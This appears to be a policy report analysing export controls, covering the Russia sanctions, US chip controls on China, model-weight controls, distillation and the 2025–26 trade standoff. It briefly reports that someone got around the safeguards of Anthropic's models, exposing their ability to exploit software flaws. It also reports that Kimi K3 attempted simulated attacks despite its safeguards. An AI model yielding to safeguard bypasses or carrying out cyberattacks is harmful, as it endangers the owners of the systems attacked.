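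Reuters described the mechanism only shortly before the invasion. According to the Inquirer's version of the story, *How Biden could cut Russia off from world tech*, the administration would require licences for many more goods and then refuse to grant them. It was still unclear whether Europe would do the same. Three days before the invasion, an EU spokesman said the EU had not decided on any new sanctions.

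The threat was therefore clear about what Russia must not do but vague about the penalty. Morgan and Kobayashi found that a specific demand helps, but it is evidently not enough on its own.

### Why the threat failed

RUSI suggests three possible reasons. Putin may have doubted that the West would act, thought Russia could withstand the sanctions, or wanted Ukraine whatever the consequences.

Putin had reason to doubt that the West would impose severe sanctions. The West had done little after Russia's war with Georgia in 2008, and its sanctions after the annexation of Crimea in 2014 were weak. Germany depended on Russian gas, and Hungary's prime minister said publicly that sanctions were doomed to fail. Kulakevich argues in *The War in Ukraine* that Putin expected some sanctions but thought a quick victory would keep them light.

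In her model, outside states increase their support for the victim only if the benefit exceeds the extra cost. The benefit is their stake in the outcome multiplied by how much the added support reduces the attacker's chance of winning. Suppose the West values Ukraine's independence at 10. If strong support would cut Russia's chance of victory from 80 to 50 per cent, it would justify an extra cost of up to 3. If Kyiv is about to fall and support would cut that chance only from 95 to 90 per cent, the limit is 0.5, and Western governments might decide against it. Captured Russian soldiers said they had food and fuel for only two or three days, which is consistent with Moscow expecting a short war.

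A credible threat can still be too weak to deter. *Failing to Deter Russia's War against Ukraine*, a paper from the German research institute SWP, treats credibility and effect as separate components of deterrence. The threat of chip controls was particularly weak in its effect, because a ban that damages industry over several years does little to deter a leader who expects to win in days.

Russia also seems to have stockpiled. Its imports of the most sensitive electronics from the Netherlands rose from about $20 million a month in 2021 to $63 million that December, according to the Kyiv School of Economics (KSE) study *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (Risinger, Talalaievskyi and Hilgenstock, 2026). The extra $43 million was roughly two months' normal supply. This increase suggests that some Russian buyers expected a cut-off, although most of these orders were probably placed before the public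 threat of late December.

Putin's determination to control Ukraine may have mattered more than any of this. He has called Russians and Ukrainians "one people", and he went on fighting for years under sanctions much heavier than those of 2014. A strong enough threat might still have deterred him from invading, since abandoning a war is harder than not starting one. The chip controls in particular seem most likely to have failed as a deterrent because they threatened Russia's future in high technology, which Putin appears to have valued less than Ukraine.

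The failure may also have made later threats less believable. Days before the invasion, the US secretary of state said that sanctions were meant first of all to deter Russia. Biden later tried to back away from that claim, as Jentleson recounts in *Russia-Ukraine Sanctions* (2022).

### What happened to Russia's imports

The coalition imposed its export controls when the invasion began, and later ranked 50 types of war-critical goods by priority, with integrated circuits at the top. Russia's imports of these goods fell to well under half their earlier average immediately after the controls were imposed. Starting in late 2022, imports partly recovered as Chinese suppliers stepped in.

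*Trade Sanctions* (Egorov, Korovkin and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect across a much wider range of goods, using Russian customs records to compare sanctioned and unsanctioned goods before and after the invasion. The second edition of *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (Risinger and Hilgenstock, 2026) updated the figures for war-critical goods.

| What was measured | Change | Study |
|---|---|---|
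| Sanctioned goods bought from sanctioning countries | Down 55% on average, about 72% by December 2023 | Egorov and colleagues |
| The same types of goods bought from friendly countries | Up nearly 150% | Egorov and colleagues |
| Sanctioned goods from all countries together | Down 27% through 2023 | Egorov and colleagues |
| War-critical goods from all countries | Down by more than half for an extended period | Risinger and Hilgenstock |
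| China's share of war-critical goods | From 25–30% before the war to 75–85% | Risinger and Hilgenstock |

Trade through friendly countries made up for about half of the direct loss. The fall in war-critical goods looks larger partly because the KSE researchers rely on other countries' reported sales to Russia, which miss some of the trade. The United Arab Emirates, for example, publishes no usable figures.

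Most of the replacement trade was rerouting rather than substitution. Egorov and colleagues found that about two-thirds of the increase in trade through countries friendly to Russia consisted of goods made in the sanctioning countries. Hong Kong replaced European suppliers of processors and other integrated circuits, and Risinger and colleagues think many of these chips were Western products resold by intermediaries at a higher price. Even so, Hong Kong's monthly sales of the most sensitive electronics barely matched the prewar sales of Dutch suppliers alone.

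The third countries were sometimes open to pressure. In December 2023 the United States threatened sanctions on foreign banks that handled payments for Russia's arms industry. India's monthly sales of certain electronic components to Russia rose from at most about $10 million in 2023 to $137 million in August 2024. They fell to $7 million in September, after a reported American warning to Indian banks. China is harder to pressure because of its size, and its trade with Russia supports Kilcrease's warning about outside suppliers, which she based on her 20 cases.

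Russia's declared imports of Intel processors fell by 95 per cent in 2024 and those of AMD processors by 81 per cent, to about 37,000 units in total, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel and AMD imports in Russia fell by up to 95%*. Russian companies dispute the figures, and a well-established black market makes them doubtful.

The sanctions had changed little by August 2026. The KSE Institute's *Sanctions and the Russian Economy* (2026) describes a stagnating Russian economy and further measures against evasion, but says the Iran war's disruption of energy supplies had prevented stronger action against Russian energy exports.

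### Higher prices, and the effect on weapons

By 2025 Russia was paying China about 300 per cent more for war-critical goods than China's other customers paid. Russia already paid a premium in 2021, so the controls did not cause all of it. Across all suppliers, Russia's premium over world prices stayed below 50 per cent for most of the war and seems to have declined recently. Risinger and Hilgenstock warn that these results depend heavily on how they combine prices for very different goods. The French study *Working Around Sanctions* (CEPII, 2025) estimates that Russia's import prices for strategic products rose 122 per cent, and it attributes Russia's higher import prices mainly to exporters' profit margins.

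The effect on arms production is less certain. Egorov and colleagues found that Russian firms that had relied on sanctioned imports lost 14 per cent of their revenue compared with similar firms. The loss was about 20 per cent in science and technology. Firms that had ever done military-related procurement work also declined. The value of government contracts that the affected firms won fell by 31 per cent.

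The study compares one group of firms with another and does not count missiles or tanks, so total weapons production could have grown while the affected firms fell behind. Russia was greatly expanding its arms industry at the time, and its imports of computer-controlled machine tools rose despite the controls. Ukrainian authorities still regularly find Western components in Russian weapons. The controls did not stop weapons production, but they probably made it slower and more expensive than it would otherwise have been.

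The Carnegie Endowment (2024) called Russia "exceptionally resilient" and its success in acquiring advanced components unexpected. That verdict is fair if the controls were meant to stop the war effort. But Russia lost a quarter to a half of the targeted imports, which is substantial for a country that badly needed them.

### Ordinary chips and AI chips

A chip embargo could probably do more damage to an AI project than the Russian case suggests, because weapons need far fewer chips, and cheaper ones. Russia imported $502 million of foreign chips in the first half of 2023, according to customs data cited in The Moscow Times' *Russia Imports $500M in Foreign-Made Microchips So Far in 2023* (2023). An AI project that needed 200,000 advanced chips at $30,000 each would have to spend $6 billion, about six years of Russia's chip imports at that rate.

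Small purchases are easier to hide. Russia had bought an almost negligible share of the coalition's exports of war-critical goods, while China bought so much that nobody could detect resales to Russia in the overall figures. Smugglers have moved AI chips too. Journalists have reported that $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips reached China, but at $30,000 each that is about 33,000 chips, a sixth of what the imagined project needs.

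A mark-up on chips also matters much more to an AI developer than to a missile maker. If chips make up 1 per cent of a missile's cost, a premium of 300 per cent makes the missile 3 per cent more expensive, which a government at war will pay. If chips make up 60 per cent of the cost of an AI data centre, the same premium raises the total by 180 per cent. A rich state might pay that too, but it would get far less computing power for its money.

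Russia could also rely on China, a large neighbour outside the coalition. If China were the target, no other country could supply it in the same way, because the main suppliers of advanced chips are the United States and its partners. A smaller state that threatened others with AI might still turn to China, though China could sell only what its own industry could spare.

Finally, Putin could lose access to advanced technology and still hope to take Ukraine, but an AI project that runs short of chips may fail outright. A threat to cut off a government's chips could therefore deter it by making success unlikely, unless it already had enough. The threat would also give it time to stockpile, as Russia apparently did, and because AI chips are durable, its stockpile would be useful for much longer than Russia's.

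## US chip controls on China since 2022: how much capability they denied

The American chip controls on China were at first meant only to deny it chips, and Washington made no demand that Beijing could meet to have them lifted. This makes them the best test so far of how denial affects an AI industry.

### The rules of 2022, 2023 and 2024

On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department barred exports to China of advanced AI chips, the machines for making them and technical support from Americans, as Le, Bui and colleagues (2026) summarise the rules in *GPS-BENCH*. Officials now judge how advanced a chip is mainly by its total processing performance (TPP):

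TPP = operations per second, in trillions × bit length of the numbers processed

Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. It runs twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, which gives the same TPP. Multiplying by the bit length keeps a seller from changing a chip's TPP by quoting its speed at a different precision.

Under the 2022 rules, a chip needed a licence for export to China if it scored at least 4,800 on the rules' measure of calculating speed and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. The data rate matters for training, where thousands of chips constantly pass results to one another. Nvidia kept the calculating speed of its chips and lowered their data rate so that they didn't need a licence.

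| Nvidia chip | Trillion 16-bit operations a second | TPP | Link, gigabytes a second | Position under the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 600 | Controlled from October 2022 |
| A800 | 312 | 4,992 | 400 | Under the 2022 link limit |
| H100 | 989 | 15,824 | 900 | Controlled from October 2022 |
| H800 | 989 | 15,824 | 400 | Under the 2022 link limit |
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 900 | Under a 2023 limit of 2,400 |

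In October 2023 the US Commerce Department dropped its test of how fast a chip could exchange data with other chips, so any chip that scored at least 4,800 for computing power needed a licence. It also set a lower limit of 2,400 for many weaker chips and began measuring computing power per square millimetre, to stop sellers from getting round the limits with several small, dense chips. Nvidia responded with the H20, which scored 2,368.

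Chips designed to comply with the controls became a large part of China's supply. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the think tank CSIS, counted 790,000 A800s and H800s and projected another 1.9 million H20s and similar chips for 2024 and 2025. Together they would make up almost 60 per cent of the 4.6 million AI chips it expected China to have by the end of 2025. The projection assumed that planned deliveries would go ahead and excluded smuggled and rented chips.

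The redrawn limits still denied China some computing power, since an H20 calculates at only 15 per cent of the speed of an H100. A fixed limit also denies more each year as the best chips improve. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) finds that 16-bit performance has doubled every 1.43 years, so after three years a chip at the limit is about four times further behind the best. The paper estimates the performance gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips at 23.6 times, and calculates that a recent loosening would shrink it to 3.54 times. That is a reduction by a factor of about 6.7, almost exactly the ratio between the speeds of an H20 and an H200, which Washington agreed in January 2026 to license case by case.

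The Netherlands has kept ASML from selling its extreme-ultraviolet chipmaking machines to China since 2019. SMIC, China's leading chip foundry, nonetheless made 7-nanometre-class chips in 2022 with older machines, by splitting each fine pattern into several coarser exposures. It could still buy some advanced tools because the rules restricted particular factories. According to Tom's Hardware's *Despite US sanctions, China has enough AI processors*, from October 2024, SMIC had linked a restricted factory to an unrestricted one with a bridge that carried wafers between them. The unrestricted factory could import the tools legally.

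In December 2024 the United States banned sales of high-bandwidth memory to China, extended its export controls to more chipmaking tools, and added Chinese companies from across the semiconductor supply chain to the Entity List. The memory ban came 26 months after the first chip rules, and Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, was still drawing on stockpiles of foreign memory in 2026.

### From chips to weights and models

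Chip controls alone can slow a rival's work on its own AI model, but they do not stop it from obtaining a finished one. In January 2025, the Biden administration extended export controls to model weights, the trained parameters of an AI system. Its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion covered closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (Woodward and Rogoyski, *Sovereign by necessity?*, 2026). A developer would reach that figure by running 30,000 H100s for a little over three months at 40 per cent of their peak speed. The framework also gave eighteen close allies preferential access to American chips and capped imports for most other countries. The Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025, before its main obligations took effect.

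On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department went further and told Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person, anywhere, access to its Mythos and Fable models. The department reportedly acted because someone had found a way around the models' safeguards, which exposed their ability to find and exploit software flaws. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, and Anthropic could not quickly tell them apart from other users, so it switched the models off for everybody. Two weeks later the department exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos. International access to Fable returned on 1 July with tighter safeguards.

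Legal commentators regard this as the first use of export controls against access to a running model. It showed that Washington can withdraw a model within days, which it cannot do with a chip already in a foreign data centre. But the order was poorly suited to targeting a particular rival, since businesses in allied countries lost access without warning. It also could not restrict models that others publish, such as Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot announced a month later. Woodward and Rogoyski compare such models with the encryption software of the 1990s, whose spread the United States tried to stop but could not, because copying it cost almost nothing.

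### How much computing power China has

Estimates of China's computing power differ mainly in what they count. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates the equivalent of 2.8 million H100s, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, with a likely range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. That is 14 per cent of a world total of about 20 million, with a range of 9 to 24 per cent. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank that wants tighter controls, has a later and higher estimate of 4.6 million, which it expects to nearly double to 8.8 million in 2027, according to the Russian technology site ServerNews (2026).

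CSIS counted 14.3 million AI chips in the United States at the end of 2025, only about three times China's number, but this count treats an H20 as equal to an H100. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* reports IFP's finding that the leading American laboratories have about 16 times the computing power of their Chinese counterparts, even with rented chips included. The comparison between laboratories seems the most useful for judging who can train the most dangerous system. However, CSIS points out that one laboratory could be enough, and that a single Chinese developer could match the largest American training runs of 2025 if Beijing pooled the country's chips. CSIS expects that by 2030 one frontier model may need millions of chips, and pooling would no longer suffice.

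*America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard*, in the Hindustan Times, reports IFP's estimate that smuggled and rented chips supply more than two-fifths of China's stock of AI chips. China can make far less itself than the United States can. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. The Hudson Institute cites even lower figures from IFP, with Huawei producing the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips and the United States 6.89 million.

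The market researcher DIGITIMES forecasts that Chinese vendors will ship 2.12 million AI accelerators in 2026, about 13 per cent of the world market. DIGITIMES counts units from all Chinese vendors, while Epoch AI measures the computing power of Huawei's output, so the forecast is not directly comparable with Epoch AI's much less favourable figure for China.

Memory limits Huawei's output of AI chips more than SMIC's manufacturing capacity does. SemiAnalysis, a chip consultancy, forecast that SMIC could process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026, up from 45,000 at the end of 2025, and estimated that at most 20,000 of those would yield millions of processor dies for Huawei. But each AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory. CXMT, the Chinese company trying to supply it, has begun making a generation of this memory that South Korean firms shipped in 2022, and only a fifth of its output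 is usable. According to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*, 16 per cent of Huawei's AI chips in 2026 use Chinese memory. The rest use stockpiled or smuggled memory, or slower substitutes.

Unlike installed chips, a stockpile of memory runs down, much as Japan's oil did, because every chip Huawei builds uses some of it. Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei had only Chinese memory, its output could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028. China's planners can therefore foresee a shortage, but unlike Japan's, they can also expect domestic supply to grow afterwards.

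Huawei's best chips are also weaker than Nvidia's, which Hudson puts at five to eight times as powerful. At one doubling every 1.43 years, Nvidia would need 3.3 to 4.3 years to make that much progress, close to Epoch AI's estimate that Huawei trails by three to four years. Epoch AI expects the delay to stay roughly constant through 2030, while Hudson thinks Nvidia's chips could be 17 times as powerful as Huawei's by 2027, a lead of nearly six years at the same rate.

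The controls created only part of this gap. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, so they would have bought fewer chips even in a free market. But they still wanted more than they could get. Tencent's president told analysts in late 2026 that a shortage would slow its model training, and Alibaba's chief executive said his company's shortage could worsen over two years. Executives are reluctant to report shortages to investors, so their statements are better evidence of denied capability than most outside estimates.

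### Why Chinese models are only months behind

Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average, and IFP puts the lag at six and a half months. Both lags seem far shorter than one would expect from a sixteenfold gap in computing power.

A large advantage in computing power produces a modest lead in time, mostly because capability rises with each doubling of computing power. IFP calculates from past trends that a sixteenfold advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months, or a little over three months for each of the four doublings.

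Chinese developers recover about half of that lead through distillation, which means asking a stronger model millions of questions and training their own models on its answers. Anthropic says Alibaba alone exchanged more than 151 million messages with its Claude models in three months. IFP estimates that distillation recovers 6.5 months of the lead, which is as useful to the Chinese laboratories as having four times as many chips.

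ChinaTalk thinks that, besides distillation, followers benefit from buying training data months later at a fraction of the price and from knowing which methods have already worked. It estimates that without any of these advantages, the lag would be 13 to 14 months. It also suspects the measured lag is about two months too short, because American companies often use their best models internally for months before releasing them.

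The same conversion gives a rough estimate of how long the controls delayed China. If American laboratories would still have had four times as much computing power under free trade, because they are richer, the controls account for the remaining factor of four, or about six and a half months of delay. If American labs would have had only twice as much, the controls account for a factor of eight, or nearly ten months. The free-trade figure and the assumption that past trends still hold are both guesses, but it would be hard to get a delay of several years from these numbers.

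Half a year can still be a large difference in ability. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre found that over 18 months the best public models came to complete nearly six times as many steps of a simulated attack. At that pace, a model seven months behind would complete about half as many steps as the leader. British and American government testers found something close to this in July 2026, when they compared Kimi K3 with the leading closed models on a simulated company network:

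| Test | Kimi K3 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|
| Average progress through a 32-step attack | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |
| Complete attacks in ten attempts | 1 | 6 or 7 |
| Full control gained in 41 browser-engine tasks | 0 | About 20 |

The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so ordinary users would have got less from them. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks.

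When a government threatens to use AI, a delay of this size gives defenders time to repair their systems, but they still face the threat. 80,000 Hours expects China to match Mythos within months. The full sixteenfold gap still limits how many copies of a model China can run at once, because distillation does not help with that.

The lag may now be growing. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the lag could reach nine months, as American developers crack down on distillation while Washington tightens the controls. Zhipu, one of the smaller Chinese developers, had already missed the planned November release of its next model, according to Lin's *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*.

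### Did the controls provoke China's drive for self-sufficiency?

Critics say the controls pushed China into building the industry they were meant to hold back. *Strategic Stalemates* (Liu and Lee, 2026) argues that export controls often unintentionally boost China's self-reliance and research. Nvidia, which has an interest in selling more chips, made the same argument for years.

China's policy of self-sufficiency is older than the controls, as its main programmes show.

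| Year | China | United States and allies |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | First national chip fund, about 139 billion yuan | |
| 2015 | *Made in China 2025*, with a goal of meeting 70 per cent of chip demand at home by 2025 | |
| 2019 | Second chip fund, about 204 billion yuan | Entity List entry for Huawei; ASML's best machines withheld |
| 2022 | | First chip rules against China |
| 2024 | Third chip fund, 344 billion yuan | Ban on high-bandwidth memory |

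The second fund was 47 per cent larger than the first, and the third was 69 per cent larger than the second. The controls may explain the larger second increase, but the difference is modest. Le and colleagues classify the third fund as a response to the subsidies that Congress gave American chipmakers in 2022, which is at least as plausible. Comparing the periods before and after 2022 is also imprecise, because American pressure on Huawei began in 2019 and the company's plan to remove American components from its supply chain dates from that dispute.

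Chinese companies' chip purchases changed much more than state funding did. Huawei's share of the Chinese market for AI processors roughly doubled in two years, to a fifth in 2025. Nvidia had 66 per cent of the market in 2024, and analysts at Bernstein expect that to fall to about 8 per cent in the coming years, according to Tom's Hardware. Chinese AI companies had little reason to buy a slower domestic chip while they could buy Nvidia's. Beijing's funds had financed domestic chip supply since 2014, and the controls gave the chipmakers customers. Those customers bring revenue, and their engineers find faults in the chips and write software for them.

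Market share overstates China's progress, though. If imports stop and domestic factories produce no more than before, the domestic share rises to 100 per cent even though the country has fewer chips. TrendForce (2026), a market researcher, expects Chinese suppliers to take nearly 90 per cent of the country's high-end market in 2026, and the bank UBS expects a similar share in 2028. Both forecasts are consistent with Epoch AI's finding that Huawei produces very little computing power compared with Nvidia.

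Beijing's choices suggest that China would now pursue self-sufficiency even without American pressure. When Washington agreed to license H200 exports, China in effect blocked the chip's import to protect domestic chipmakers. Supporters of the controls can take this as proof that Beijing wanted independence all along, while critics can reply that the controls made Beijing stop trusting American suppliers. Either way, a promise to resume sales has lost much of its value as a concession. Morgan and Miers set aside this problem with irreversible sanctions as peculiar.

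Chinese analysts tend to expect both a lasting gap with American models and a faster move to domestic chips. Xiang Ligang, a telecoms expert, told the state-run Global Times in November 2026 that the gap between the best Chinese and American models "could persist for quite some time", partly because large training clusters are so expensive. He thinks China can compete on cheap, practical AI instead. Ma Jihua, another analyst, said a long halt in Nvidia's shipments could speed up the move to domestic chips. Xiang's prediction is notable in a state newspaper that usually presents American pressure as futile.

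A 2026 simulation is only weak evidence on this question. Le and colleagues had a language model play ten parties to the 2022 controls, among them the US government, Nvidia's side of the industry, China's government and its chip factories. The simulated Chinese government rated the controls as good for itself, much as the self-sufficiency argument implies. Over ten rounds the parties made 270 attempts to persuade one another, and none changed its position. The real US government did change its position, relaxing its controls after years of lobbying by chip companies. The model's training data also very likely included accounts of the 2022 controls, so its answers may repeat published opinion.

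The practical question is whether the provoked effort outweighs what the controls deny. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a research note from December 2026, estimates how many times more computing power the United States would have than Chinese firms in 2030:

| American policy | China's chip output grows slowly | China's chip output grows fast |
|---|---|---|
| Looser, with Chinese firms renting from American cloud companies | 5 times | 3 times |
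| Tight and well enforced | 17 times | 5 times |

Tight controls would give the United States a much larger lead before 2030 than looser ones, even on the critics' strongest assumption, that tight controls guarantee fast growth in China's output and looser ones guarantee slow growth. The American lead in 2030 is then five times in both cases, but under tight controls it would be 12 times in 2027, by Rhodium's estimate. So the self-sufficiency argument would have to rest on what happens after 2030, when a China with a mature chip industry might be beyond the reach of any control. That is a serious worry if dangerous AI is still decades away, but not if it arrives before then.

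### Whether to tighten depends on how near superintelligence is

Jake Sullivan, US national security adviser when the controls began, and Tal Feldman based an argument on this dependence in *Foreign Affairs* in January 2026. Kritik Bakış's *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reprints it in full. Sullivan and Feldman ask whether AI is heading for superintelligence or a long plateau, whether rivals can easily copy a breakthrough, and whether China is racing for the frontier. Each question has two possible answers, which gives eight possible worlds. They discuss chip controls most in the four where China is racing.

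| Superintelligence within reach? | Copying | What chip controls can do |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Hard | Protect a lead that could be decisive, so tighten them to the limits of enforcement |
| Yes | Easy | Buy time, unless China has its own chips, in which case almost nothing |
| No | Hard | Slow China, provided they do not hinder American sales elsewhere |
| No | Easy | Little, and they may hurt American efforts to win foreign markets |

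Sullivan and Feldman want officials to choose the world they think most likely, test each policy against it, and hedge against the worst of the others. On the evidence so far, China falls between the first two rows. It copies models within months but has not been able to copy the chip industry, so the controls delay China but do not secure a lasting US lead.

Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right* (February 2026) accepts the framework but reaches the opposite conclusion. It argues that AI progress has stalled, so strict controls would shut American firms out of the world's largest chip market for little benefit. It also points to Zhipu's GLM-5, a strong coding model built on Chinese chips. Later evidence weakens both points. Within months, Anthropic had a model that found critical flaws in every major operating system and browser, and reports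 blame further delay to GLM-5's already late successor on the loss of rented computing power.

Even in February, doubt about superintelligence was not enough to support the Brookings argument. Suppose tight controls are worth 10 to the United States if superintelligence is near and cost 2 in lost sales otherwise. The controls are then worth having if the chance that superintelligence is near exceeds one in six. Someone who thinks a plateau is likely could still favour them. To reject them, that person would have to argue that the chance is very small or that the controls cost much more than in this example.

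*AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), published by the London institute Chatham House, argues that chips are not a lasting choke point, because smugglers move them and developers keep finding ways to do more with less computing power. The smuggling is real, but the efficiency argument is weaker. If a new method triples what everyone can do with a chip, the side with 16 times the computing power keeps the same 16-fold lead. Efficiency helps the side with less computing power catch up only if it keeps its methods secret or discovers them faster, and ChinaTalk notes that laboratories with more chips can run more experiments.

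Chatham House's own proposal is more persuasive. It recommends combining limits on large training runs, checks on who rents computing power and controls on access to the models themselves, since evading all three is harder than evading one. Distillation shows why this matters, because a country that restricts chips but leaves its models open to copying lets its rival recover much of the capability it was denied. The institute adds that such a system needs agreement among allies, which Washington's abrupt policy changes have made harder to get.

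Supporters of tighter controls have yet to say how large a lead would be enough. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people in Washington how far ahead the United States should be before it could risk slowing its own AI development, and nobody had a clear answer. Evaluations had shown Chinese models behind all year, but American commentators kept describing China as catching up. Without an agreed figure, officials cannot say when the controls have denied China enough, and Beijing has no reason to expect them to end.

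## Retaliation and bargaining: the US–China standoff of 2025 and the risk over Taiwan

US chip controls slowed China's AI industry, but in 2025 China began to withhold minerals that American industry needs. Each government imposed restrictions on the other that year and withdrew some of them within months. The exchange shows how a large target can hurt a state that puts economic pressure on it. Because tariffs, minerals and chips were all in dispute at once, it is hard to tell which concessions were exchanged for which.

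### April to August: magnets and the H20

Rare earths are 17 metals, several of which go into the powerful permanent magnets in car motors, weapons and data centres. China refines about 91 per cent of the rare earths used in magnets and makes 94 per cent of the magnets, according to the International Energy Agency's commentary *With new export controls on critical minerals, supply concentration risks become reality* (2025). On 4 April 2025, two days after President Trump announced his "reciprocal" tariffs, China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths and some magnets made with them. The commerce ministry's *Announcement No.18 of 2025* (2025) gave national security and non-proliferation as the reasons and named no target country.

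On 9 April US officials told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell China the H20, the chip it had designed to stay within the 2023 limit. The tariffs are the more likely cause of China's mineral controls, which came before the licence requirement and so were not a reply to it.

The H20 ban led Nvidia to take a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and purchase commitments in the first quarter, and stopped it from shipping another $2.5 billion of H20s (Nvidia, 2025). The company expected to lose about $8 billion in sales the next quarter. Completed and blocked H20 sales in the first quarter totalled $7.1 billion, or 15 per cent of the revenue Nvidia would have had without the ban. The Commerce Department also restricted a comparable AMD chip, according to *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China* (Nellis and Freifeld).

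Beijing could not learn much about American resolve from these losses, because Nvidia, not the government, bore them, and Washington gained by keeping the chips out of China. In a regulatory filing, Nvidia (2025) said officials were worried that the H20 might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Nvidia also said they had told it the licence requirement would last indefinitely, but the requirement lasted four months.

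China's licensing rules affected American factories almost at once. In May China sent the United States 46 tonnes of rare-earth magnets, 93 per cent below the previous year's monthly average, according to Adamas Intelligence, a research firm. Fortune (2025) reported that Ford idled its Explorer plant in Chicago for a week that month. The IEA found that prices for some rare earths in Europe reached six times those in China.

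Most of this did not show up in total export figures. TrendForce (2025) noted that China's rare-earth exports rose 23 per cent in May to 5,865 tonnes, because the licences covered only some types. But *China’s rare earth exports slump in May as magnet sales curbed* reported that exports of rare-earth products, which include magnets, fell 61 per cent from a year earlier. China could therefore hurt particular industries while its miners and refiners kept most of their foreign sales.

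Both governments then relaxed their measures. China's commerce ministry said on 8 June that it would resume granting permits, and three days later Trump claimed a tentative deal, according to Argus' *Ford stops factories on tight rare earths supply* (2025). In July the United States lifted restrictions on chip-design software, according to Pham and Scholten's *The Chain of Peace* (2026). In August it let Nvidia sell the H20 again in return for a share of the revenue.

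Washington gave up more than Beijing. China kept its licensing system and could slow shipments again at any time, much as Roosevelt had hoped to control the flow of oil to Japan. Beijing could infer that Washington would drop a chip control it had called indefinite. Washington learned that Beijing was willing to force American factories to close in a trade dispute, even at the risk of driving China's customers to look for other suppliers.

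Resuming H20 sales gained the United States very little. Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the chip, and production stopped in late August, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia resumes production of AI chips for sale in China*.

### September to November: wider threats and a truce

On 29 September the Commerce Department extended its export restrictions on the companies it lists to any firm at least half owned by them. The rule adds together the stakes of different listed companies, according to *United States and China Negotiate One Year Trade Deal*, a law firm's note to clients. If one listed company owned 30 per cent of a Chinese firm and another owned 25 per cent, exporters would need a licence to supply that firm even though it was not on any list itself. The rule was a weak signal of resolve because it cost the US government almost nothing. Exporters bore most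 of the expense, since they had to trace the owners of their Chinese customers.

Ten days later China announced much wider controls of its own. It added five rare earths to the original seven, along with processing equipment and many battery materials. From 1 December, foreign companies would also have needed a Chinese licence for goods made outside China if certain Chinese materials made up more than 0.1 per cent of their value. China had applied the logic of the American foreign direct product rule to an input that chip factories and AI data centres both use.

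Trump threatened a further 100 per cent tariff, and within weeks the two governments settled. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) lists what each side promised, and Fortune (2025) reports that Washington dropped the threatened tariff.

| Subject | China's side | American side |
|---|---|---|
| Newest export controls | Suspend the October controls | Suspend the ownership rule for a year |
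| Older mineral controls | General licences for rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite | |
| Tariffs | Suspend retaliatory tariffs announced since March | Remove 10 percentage points, and keep further increases on hold until November 2026 |
| Companies | End investigations of American chip firms | |
| Shipping | Remove countermeasures | Suspend measures against Chinese shipping for a year |
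| Farm goods | Buy 12 million tonnes of soybeans by the end of 2025, then 25 million a year for three years | |

The White House said the general licences effectively ended the mineral controls China had imposed since 2023. But China can withdraw a licence more easily than it could restore a repealed law, and it limited some of its other concessions to a year. According to Morrison Foerster's *United States and China Reach Trade Agreement*, these included the suspension of penalties on American companies that China had listed as unreliable.

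The exchange of export controls mostly returned the two countries to where they had been in late September. The ownership rule had been in force for six weeks, according to the dates in DLA Piper's *US trade deal with China update* (2025), and much of what China gave up in return had not yet taken effect. Each government could infer that the other would rather settle than face the full measures, but neither learned how long the other would have held out.

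### The H200 and Beijing's own limits

The truce did not mention AI chips, but in December 2025 the United States agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200 in return for 25 per cent of the revenue. This was a much bigger concession than allowing sales of the H20, since the H200 calculates more than six times as fast. China did not publicly give anything in exchange.

The fee allowed Beijing to estimate how much the control was worth to Washington. At $30,000 a chip, the US government would collect $7,500. If it makes that trade willingly, it must value keeping one H200 out of China at no more than $7,500 plus its other gains from the sale. Those gains might be large, and could include revenue for Nvidia's research, continued Chinese reliance on American chips, or Chinese restraint on mineral export restrictions. Even so, allowing sales for a fee makes the control look less like a vital security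 measure.

Over the following months, Beijing did more than Washington to hold up the sales.

| 2026 | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| January | Moves to case-by-case licensing | Gives ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and DeepSeek preliminary approval |
| February | Licenses "small amounts" for specific customers | |
| March | Has licensed many customers | Reportedly approves many customers |
| May | Has cleared ten companies, with purchases of up to 75,000 chips | Issues guidance, after which companies pull back |
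| July | Licenses more buyers | Deliveries remain negligible |
| August | | Lets ByteDance and Tencent take the first deliveries |

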